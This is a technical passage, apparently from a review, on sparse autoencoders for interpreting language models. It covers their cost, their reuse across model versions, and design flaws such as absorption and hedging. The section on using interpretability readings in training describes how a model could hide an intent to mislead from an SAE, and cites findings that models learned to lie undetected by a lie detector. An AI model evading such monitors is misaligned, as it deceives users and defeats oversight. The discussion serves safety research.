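Each SAE is large compared with the part of the model it describes. A block of Gemma-2-2B has about 78 million weights, and the SAE in the example has more than four times as many. If the ratio of latents to dimensions stays the same, doubling the width of a model quadruples the size of each SAE. Fitting one such SAE after every block of Gemma-2-2B would take about 57 billion operations per token, including the model's own forward pass, compared with about 16 billion for pretraining. The fitting still takes less computation overall because it uses far fewer tokens, but larger dictionaries tend to be trained on more tokens. Lieberum and colleagues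 trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion. The larger SAE has 64 times as many latents and four times as many tokens, so the SAE itself takes 256 times as much computation to train.

Since 2024 several teams have published suites of SAEs that cover many layers of a model. Gemma Scope was the first large open suite, and Llama Scope followed within months. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the first suite's approach to the Gemma 3 models. A team at Alibaba then added SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which were trained further to follow users' requests (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*).

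| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Latents per SAE | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes of activations |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All | 32,000 and 128,000 | Can run on one A100 per SAE |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | About 110 petabytes of data; over 1 trillion weights trained |
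| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All in the two smaller models, 0 to 8 in the largest | 16,000 and 65,000 | 14 Nvidia H20-3e processors |

Of the four, only Gemma Scope has a published figure for total computation, which is about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of that computation is about 6 × 10²² operations. This is twice the estimate above for pretraining Gemma-2-2B, though the suite also covers the 9B model and part of the 27B. The suite has over 2,000 SAEs, counting the versions with different sparsity.

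Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 with figures that imply about five times as much storage as the original Gemma Scope. The suite has more than 20 times as many weights as the five Gemma 3 models it is used to interpret, which have about 44 billion in total. The Qwen3 SAEs were a smaller project, trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens depending on the model. He, Wang and colleagues name their hardware but not how long they used it.

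Some of the trillion weights in Gemma Scope 2 belong to lenses that span several layers. In one type, the crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones in the set. Four layers give 10 combinations of reading and writing layers, and 26 would give 351, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents. They also initialized these lenses with SAEs they had already trained on single layers, leaving out latents that duplicated one from an earlier layer.

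*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shrinks the SAE itself by allowing each latent's direction only a few nonzero entries, at positions picked at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, with 7 nonzero entries out of 2,048, the dictionary had 293 times fewer learned values, and its loss recovered was 84 percent of an ordinary SAE's. Gao and colleagues pointed out that loss recovered is a lenient measure. The restriction is also strange for the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

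Once a suite of SAEs is published, others can use it without repeating the training. Google DeepMind's page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, part of the second suite, shows how to load an SAE in a few lines of code and recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most purposes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated SAEs from four public suites using at most 150,000 activations for each, whereas every SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion. A suite can also save work in smaller experiments. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares a new method with SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some trained for the experiment on only 50 million tokens and others taken from Gemma Scope.

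Reusing an SAE depends on knowing how the original team prepared its data. Qwen-Scope, another suite for Qwen models, leaves out unusually long activations, but its documentation does not specify the cut-off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. When many studies use the same SAE, its mistakes also affect all of them, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had fitted its own.

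### Carrying an SAE over to a changed model

An SAE describes the activations that one set of weights produces, but developers usually train a pretrained base model further to hold conversations, and may later fine-tune it for a particular use or compress it. If each version needed its own SAEs, researchers would have to repeat the fitting every time. After Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, researchers waited nine months for the matching suite of SAEs.

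SAEs fitted to a base model often work on its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and spliced in reconstructions from two sets of SAEs, one fitted to the base model and one to the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they compared less well on explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

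Suppose a base model's activations vary only in their first two components, and chat training adds a third. An SAE fitted to the base model might reconstruct the new activation (2, 3, 1) as (2, 3, 0). The reconstruction keeps 13/14, or 93 percent, of the squared length, and the loss barely changes if the third component seldom affects the next token. But the SAE has missed the component that chat training added, which is often what a researcher comparing the two models wants to find.

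He, Shu and colleagues ran a similar test on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with about 4,000 real conversations. Neither the loss gap nor the number of active latents got noticeably worse, except at the last layer, an exception they did not investigate. At layer 15, one SAE's loss gap was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model. They warn that the smaller gap doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better, because the chat model's predictions on these conversations may be less sensitive to errors. Changing the text can also affect the fit, even when the weights stay the same. They had trained their SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the squared error was 12 percent higher near the end of passages eight times as long.

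Researchers can also start from the old SAE. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base SAEs on the chat models' responses. This converges faster than training from scratch and makes the two sets of SAEs easier to compare. He, Wang and colleagues instead fitted their SAEs directly to the chat versions of Qwen3, using educational web pages and no conversations.

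The Qwen3 SAEs still contained a latent connected to refusing requests. Adding its direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one test from 68.5 to 95 percent. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2 to 51.6 percent, so the latent was not specific to refusing harmful requests.

Keeping the original SAE makes it easier to compare many versions of a model. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three base models on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts were new to the model. They trained 35 versions of each model for fixed periods of 10 to 50 epochs (passes through the data), as well as versions that stopped early. The more new facts the training contained, the worse the models did on test questions. If each version had its own SAE, latent 500 in one would have no particular connection to latent 500 in another.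 They used the base model's SAE throughout, so they could look for latents whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of new facts.

They then edited these latents in the worst-performing versions. Changing a single latent restored some of the lost accuracy, and a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts also got 72 to 87 percent of the recovered answers right. So some of the base SAE's directions still affected the fine-tuned models. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how well the whole dictionary had carried over, and it can't show what fine-tuning added outside the dictionary.

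Compression also changes the weights, but it aims to preserve the model's behaviour. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by setting half the weights in their blocks to zero. They chose the weights that mattered least, as measured by the size of each weight multiplied by the strength of its input. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones fitted to the pruned models. The results below are for layer 12 of the pruned Gemma-2-2B.

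| Place | Explained variance, original SAE | Explained variance, new SAE | Loss gap, original SAE | Loss gap, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.109 | 0.172 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.750 | not comparable | not comparable |

The new SAEs explained more variance everywhere, but in the residual stream the original SAE damaged the model's predictions less. In tests of changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, the new residual-stream SAE did better with cities and the original did better with Nobel prize winners. For the MLP output, the original did better on all six attributes. Setting a quarter of the original SAE's weights to zero made little difference to most results.

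Gupte and colleagues conclude that a pruned model may not need new SAEs. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the new SAEs may simply have been worse. They say that both the new SAEs and the existing ones, Gemma Scope, were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. But Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data and describe the Pile as a different dataset. The two sets therefore differed in their training text as well as in the model, and an SAE's latents depend on the text it was trained on.

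These tests are a good reason to try an existing SAE before fitting a new one. But they mostly measure averages over ordinary text, which a rare behaviour that appeared during fine-tuning would hardly affect.

### Using the readings in training

In the cases so far, the model changed for reasons unrelated to the SAE. When a developer uses SAE results to decide how to change the model, interpretation and training are no longer separate. The SAE's weights φ then affect the model's weights θ, even if no gradient passes between them.

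The mildest case is using the SAE to choose training data. A developer might remove every example that activates a latent labelled "insults". If the latent also responds to medical terms, this removes medical text too, so the SAE's error affects what the new model learns.

A developer can also use an SAE to choose among finished models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have an unwanted trait, and an SAE-based check flags 9 of them with no false alarms. Discarding those 9 leaves 91 models, one of which has the trait, so the chance that a randomly picked model has it falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But the remaining model with the trait passes the check, so repeating the check won't find it.

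Training directly on the readings creates a stronger pressure. Suppose an SAE has a latent for the second component of an activation but none for the first, and the second component indicates an intention to mislead the user. At the activation (0, 3), the latent has strength 3. Penalising that strength could train the model to produce (0, 0), which removes the information, or (3, 0), which moves it to the first component, where the SAE has no latent. The reading is zero in both cases, but if misleading the user still earns a reward, training favours the second.

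In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should not train a model on what interpretability methods find, because the model will learn to defeat those methods and developers will lose them when they most need them. Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) provides some experimental support. They used a detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which answers training should reward. The models became honest if the detector was accurate enough or if training kept them close to the original model. Otherwise, they could learn to lie without setting off the detector.

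Other researchers see this as a reason to find out which uses are safe. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) found directions that represented unwanted concepts, in some cases with SAEs, and removed them from the activations during fine-tuning. This sharply reduced the harmful answers that models otherwise learned to give after training on a narrow task. The method does not reward the model when the unwanted concept goes undetected, so training puts less pressure on the model to hide information than a penalty would, though the model could still learn the concept along other directions.

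Neel Nanda, a co-author of that paper and of Gemma Scope, defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that these methods could help with safety and that not investigating them would be a mistake, but doesn't claim to know whether developers should use them on the most capable models. The disagreement with Mowshowitz is narrower than it appears, because Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with what developers do with the models they deploy.

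A developer who trains a model on SAE readings can hold out a second interpretability tool and fit it after training ends. The model is frozen again by then, so the new tool describes the weights now in use. It is a better check than the old SAE, but if it is also an SAE, it may miss the same information, including any that training has moved to where the first SAE can't detect it.

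## How the autoencoder's design shapes what it finds

An SAE's loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, whether or not the latents match the variables the model uses. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, training favours the one that needs fewer active latents, even if only the other matches the model's variables. The encoder also limits what the SAE can find, because it is one matrix multiplication followed by a simple function, so each latent can respond only to regions of activation space with certain shapes.

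More data does not always settle which description is right. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with two observations, u and v, that each occur half the time. In one explanation, there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. In another, a concept with a frequency of 75 percent produces u two times out of three and v otherwise, and a concept with a frequency of 25 percent always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but observing v identifies the concept with certainty under the first and leaves the two concepts equally likely under the second. To choose between them, researchers have to restrict which explanations they allow, and an SAE's architecture is one such restriction.

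### The regions a latent can cover

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analyze what common activation functions assume about a model's concepts. They describe the encoder as a projection that computes the pre-activations and then finds the nearest point in a set of permitted codes. ReLU permits every code without negative entries, and TopK also requires that at most k entries be nonzero. In the earlier example, the permitted codes nearest to the pre-activations are (2, 3, 0.2, 0) for ReLU and (2, 3, 0, 0) for TopK with k = 2. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection that switches each latent on or off.

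A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x + b is above zero, which is one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Suppose a model represents object size as a position along one direction, with small objects at 1, medium at 2 and large at 3. A latent can be active on everything above 1.5 or everything below 2.5, but no single latent can be active only on medium objects.

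In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's activations does not touch the smallest convex region around all the others. Two latents together can sometimes separate a concept that one cannot. For example, if one latent is active on objects with size above 1.5 and another on objects with size below 2.5, both are active only on medium objects.

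The F1 score measures how well a latent identifies a concept by combining precision (the share of cases activating the latent that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's cases that activate the latent). For a cluster surrounded by other clusters, the best single ReLU latent scored 0.405, while requiring seven latents to be active together scored 0.887. A latent that looks polysemantic may therefore mark one boundary of a coherent concept.

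A TopK latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest. With zero biases, doubling the input activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the same latents remain active. TopK therefore separates concepts mainly by angle. Fixing k also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents, although a simple yes-or-no property may need one dimension and a more complicated concept may need several.

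To show that a different design finds different concepts, Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the space of activations, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. A function called sparsemax then turns these distances into strengths that add up to 1:

z = sparsemax(−λ × squared distances)

Here λ scales the distances. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every input and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the results sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, the strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With squared distances of 0.1, 2 and 3, they are 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore varies with the activation, and each latent responds to a region around its prototype.

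| Design | Where one latent can be active | Assumption about concepts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts surrounded by others |
| TopK | Where it ranks among the top k | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension | Concepts with more than k dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near its prototype | Distance separates concepts | Concepts that overlap or occur together |

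In the first experiment, the data were two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. For comparison, a latent that fires on every example of a concept and on twice as many examples outside it scores 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

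The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. The other three designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained more than 80 percent of the variance in nearly all of them at most settings.

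The pattern also appeared in trained networks. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial English grammar, SpaDE had a latent for each part of speech that matched it perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched less closely and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes more closely than those of the other designs.

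These results support the argument about assumptions better than they support SpaDE. An SAE built from prototypes should describe clusters around a centre well, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Language models probably represent many concepts at once. If an activation is the sum of one of 7 day vectors and one of 12 month vectors, an SAE with ordinary directions can describe every combination with 19 latents. A prototype that lies close to the data represents only one combination of day and month, so covering them all takes 84 prototypes.

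*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In its tests, SpaDE fitted to Llama-3.1-8B explained only about 62 percent of the variance, compared with at least 84 percent for the standard designs.

### Absorption: when the general latent falls silent

Even if every concept has its own direction and a flat boundary can separate it, sparsity can still produce the wrong latents. Suppose a general property, "starts with S", has the direction (1, 0), and a specific one, "the word short", has the direction (0, 1). Of the tokens that start with S, 70 percent have the activation (1, 0) and 30 percent have (1, 1). The averages in the table cover only these tokens.

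| | Separate latents | General property folded into the specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the specific latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on (1, 0) | General, at 1 | General, at 1 |
| Active on (1, 1) | Both, at 1 each | Specific only, at 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 | 1.0 |
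| Average sum of strengths | 1.3 | 1.12 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second needs fewer active latents and has a lower L1 penalty. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the general latent does not activate on 30 percent of the tokens that have the property. A ReLU encoder can easily do this with an encoder row of (1, −1) for the general latent, which gives a pre-activation of 1 on the first kind of token and 0 on the second. The latent's decoder direction is still (1, 0), so inspecting it would not reveal the missing activations.

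With TopK and k = 1, separate latents would leave out one component of (1, 1), for an average squared error of 0.3, while the folded version has no error. The general latent needs no special encoder row to stay inactive on (1, 1). With the row (1, 0), its pre-activation there is 1, but the specific latent's is 1.41, so TopK keeps only the specific latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered all the features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding to tokens that had both. The latents for the other two features remained correct.

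They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letter of a word as the general property because the correct answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 was active on most tokens starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead.

To find out whether latent 1085 carried the missing information, the researchers compared it with a linear probe trained to detect an initial S. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out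 of the latent, removing it no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. It also can't cover Gemma's layers after layer 17, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

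Absorption makes it hard to interpret a latent's failure to activate. A researcher who uses a latent labelled "deception" to search for deceptive text may miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents. The researcher could not detect this problem from the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

Calling a latent "general" may also assume too much. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and picked the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 percent of that letter's tokens. Only 5 percent of these latents closely matched the letter. The latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it represented something like a B near the start of the token.

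In one TopK SAE, the latent for S failed to activate on 682 tokens that start with S. On 306 of them, a latent for the fragment "st" activated instead, and that latent was also active on "estanding". Almost no absorbing latent covered a strict subset of the general latent's tokens, and on average half of an absorbing latent's tokens did not start with the letter. An apparent case of a specific concept absorbing a general one may therefore be two overlapping latents, neither of which matches the human category. In TopK SAEs, the general latent mostly had a positive pre-activation on the tokens it missed, but other latents had higher ones, so it was not among the k that were kept.

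### Splitting and combining

A larger SAE often has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". A classifier that used both latents detected the letter much better than one that used either alone.

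Splitting of this kind does little harm because the two latents together cover the letter and a researcher can find both, whereas absorption leaves gaps in places that are hard to guess. But with splitting, the number of latents for a topic is a poor measure of how many distinctions the model makes, because that number also depends on the dictionary's size.

SAEs can also combine concepts that the model represents separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". Both versions can reconstruct a red triangle exactly, but the first needs one active latent instead of two. Here too, sparsity favours latents for common combinations over latents for their parts.

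### Hedging: when there are too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each property. A different error appears when the SAE has too few latents. Suppose it has only one for the same tokens, 70 percent at (1, 0) and 30 percent at (1, 1), and the constant b_dec is kept at zero. A latent with the correct direction (1, 0) reconstructs the (1, 0) tokens exactly but misses the second component of the (1, 1) tokens, for an average squared error of 0.3. A latent with the direction (0.94, 0.35) makes a small error on every token, but its average squared error is 0.19. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones, so the latent that mixes the properties has the lower loss.

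Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe this effect in *Feature Hedging*. They trained SAEs with one latent on two artificial features, where 20 percent of the tokens with the first feature also had the second. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the ratio of 0.24 that the calculation above gives for these proportions. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent is active on the same tokens as the correct one would be.

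If the two features rarely occur together, the latent contains a negative amount of the second. If they are independent, the latent is correct, but the decoder bias b_dec includes the second feature at a strength equal to its frequency and adds that amount to every reconstruction.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Squared error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
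| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Result | The general latent has gaps | Encoder and direction both mix features |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

A researcher therefore can't remove both errors by changing the autoencoder's width. Even very large dictionaries appear to miss some features, and most features in text correlate with others, so the conditions for hedging almost certainly hold in language models.

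To measure hedging, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with an unextended copy trained on the same tokens for comparison. If an old latent had been standing in for a missing feature, its direction should change once the feature has its own latent. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

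Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, measured hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it did not reach zero in any SAE. Some of the remaining value may not reflect hedging, because the measure subtracts the change expected along random directions. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and both old and new latents tend to lie in the high-variance directions. The strong effect of width is harder to explain this way.

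### Choosing the number of active latents

Researchers choose an SAE's L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but the model presumably has its own typical number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests what happens when the two differ. In an artificial dataset with an average of 11 active features, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and features that often occur together were mixed into one another. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 also mixed correlated features.

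A value that is too low does more damage than one that is too high because the SAE has too few active latents to give each feature on a token its own. One latent then has to cover several features, as in the TopK example with k = 1. A high value can also cause errors. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the true features at k = 20 but only 23.4 percent at k = 50.

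Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but tests with known concepts offer a rough guide. In the first-letter experiments, the Gemma Scope latents were best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At low L0 they missed many cases, and at high L0 they activated on many wrong ones. The best L0 varied from letter to letter, so there may be no single value that suits every feature, and Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these figures as optimal.

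### Curved structures

All the designs except SpaDE describe activations as sums of directions. But some concepts in language models lie on curves or surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, temperatures along a line and years along a helix. When they moved the activation along these shapes, the probabilities of the matching words, such as the names of the days, changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects the model's output.

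An SAE can describe a shape such as a circle in two ways. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle with the points (2 + cos a, 2 + sin a), where the angle a gives the day. Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe every point, and their strengths trace out the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, where a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active on every part of it. Alternatively, seven latents can each point to one day, which they call tiling because each latent covers one patch of the shape. Tiling takes more latents in the dictionary, but only one is active on each day instead of two. Sparsity therefore favours tiling if the SAE has latents to spare, although this spreads the circle over seven latents whose individual labels do not mention it.

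In a third, intermediate case, called dilution, many latents with overlapping patches are active at once, but no small group of them accounts for the shape.

They prove that an SAE can capture a shape under strict conditions. The reconstruction error must be small, the dictionary must contain a group of latents that exactly spans the shape's k dimensions, and every pair of latents must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. A single absorbing latent can break the similarity limit, since the two latents in the absorption example above have a similarity of 0.71. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best code.

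The researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and spirals. Each activation was the sum of points on four of these shapes. They fitted TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. Capture was best near k = 4. At lower values, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at higher values, many redundant latents were active.

This peak's location is surprising because capturing four of these shapes at once should take about ten latents. Spanning one shape takes one to four latents, about 2.6 on average. A separate analysis of which latents were active together did find the clearest groups near ten, at k of about 8 to 16.

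None of the five kinds of SAE fitted to Llama-3.1-8B captured the shapes compactly. As the most useful latents for each shape were added one at a time, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the shape. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that followed the decade. For days of the week, latents specialised in particular days. The regions where latents were active had boundaries that depended on the SAE's design, with flat cuts for ReLU and wedges for TopK, as Hindupur and colleagues predicted.

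Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several disappointing results:

- SAEs trained with different random seeds may divide the same shape into different patches, which could account for some of the disagreement reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.
- Strengthening one latent can push the activation off the curve instead of along it, so edits to single latents often have weak or erratic effects.
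- A label based on one patch can't describe the whole shape.

Their comparison of different SAEs gives the first point some support. Individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but the codes for points on a particular shape agreed closely. They did not test whether latents on curved shapes are the ones that vary or fail. Curvature also can't be the whole explanation, since SAEs poorly recovered even the straight directions in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer.

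If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers can try to find which latents belong together afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of latents is active together more or less often than the other latents would explain. Latents that divide up a shape are rarely active together, so a strong negative link also suggests that they belong to the same group. The method recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions did not recover the groups. The researchers regard their method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

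### The text used for fitting

The SAE's training text affects which features get a latent. Leaving out a feature increases the SAE's squared error only on tokens where the feature occurs. If refusals make up 1 in 10,000 tokens of web text and 1 in 100 tokens of conversation, a latent for refusal reduces the average error 100 times as much in an SAE trained on conversations. An SAE with a limited number of latents may therefore have one for refusal if it is trained on conversations but not if it is trained on web text, even though the frozen model is the same.

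*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests how the choice of training data affects an SAE's latents, using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small conversational model. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a single direction in such models that controls refusal. An SAE fitted to the model's activations on the Pile, which is mostly web text, could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was too broad and controlled refusals less well than the direction itself. An SAE fitted to activations from conversations reconstructed the direction with fewer latents, and its latents were better for controlling refusals.

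An SAE can have a latent related to refusal even if it wasn't fitted to conversations. The Qwen3 SAEs, which He, Wang and colleagues fitted to educational web pages, also had one, although it was not specific to harmful requests. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the text. They do suggest that a search for a specific behaviour should use text in which the behaviour occurs. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe reaching rare concepts by sampling relevant text more often or by giving the worst-reconstructed examples more weight in the loss.

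### Changing the assumptions

Most proposed remedies for absorption add a preference for some kind of structure. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its latents have a fixed order, and training adds up the losses of several nested SAEs, which might use the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on. Each SAE has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

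The two-property example shows why this works against absorption. In this example, the inner SAE contains only the general latent, and the full SAE contains both latents. The table gives average squared errors without the sparsity penalty.

| General latent | Error of the inner SAE | Error of the full SAE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on (1, 1), as in absorption | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Direction (1, 0), active on both | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
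| Direction (0.98, 0.20), active on both | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Absorption now has a higher loss than the correct solution, since the inner SAE reconstructs nothing when its only latent is inactive. But the summed loss is lowest when that latent mixes in some of the specific property. The inner SAE is prone to this hedging because it is very narrow.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner losses of a Matryoshka SAE less weight to balance absorption, which subtracts the specific property from the general latent's encoder row, against hedging, which adds it. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, the two effects almost cancelled at a weight of 0.25. For Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested sizes and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, but heavier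 inner weights did better on a test of removing unwanted associations, a result they could not explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

Other variants change different parts of the method. *Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy of general and specific latents into the SAE. *C2R* (2026) attributes absorption and splitting to choosing each activation's code separately, and adds a loss term that encourages consistent choices across a batch. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts word co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Temporal SAEs, which Lamsiyah and colleagues also cover, encourage latents to change smoothly from one token to the next.

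| Variant | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | A few general concepts can reconstruct activations fairly well without the specific ones |
| Tree SAE | Concepts form a hierarchy |
| C2R | Related activations should use the same latents |
| Masked regularisation | Words that often occur together do not therefore share a feature |
| Temporal SAE | Concepts persist over neighbouring tokens |
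| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts |

Each assumption is plausible for some concepts and wrong for others. The topic of a passage persists from token to token, but the first letter of a word does not. A hierarchy may also fit the model's concepts less well than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues examined 58,104 pairs of nested letter patterns, such as words starting with "st" and words starting with "s", and found that only 0.8 percent of the corresponding latents were nested in the same way. Latents for the weekdays mostly lay outside the latent for time. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing trees with structures in which a latent can belong under several others. An SAE that forces its latents into a tree could score better on absorption tests, which assume a hierarchy defined by humans, and still describe the model less accurately.

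## Tests of whether the features come from the model or from the lens

A latent's form can depend on the model, the text, the SAE's design or the SAE's random starting weights. To separate these influences, researchers change one at a time and check whether the result changes. For example, if an SAE scores as well on a model with random weights as on the trained model, the score isn't evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

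### Changing only the random seed

A program generates an SAE's starting weights from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the seed.

Latents from separate runs have no common order, so Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

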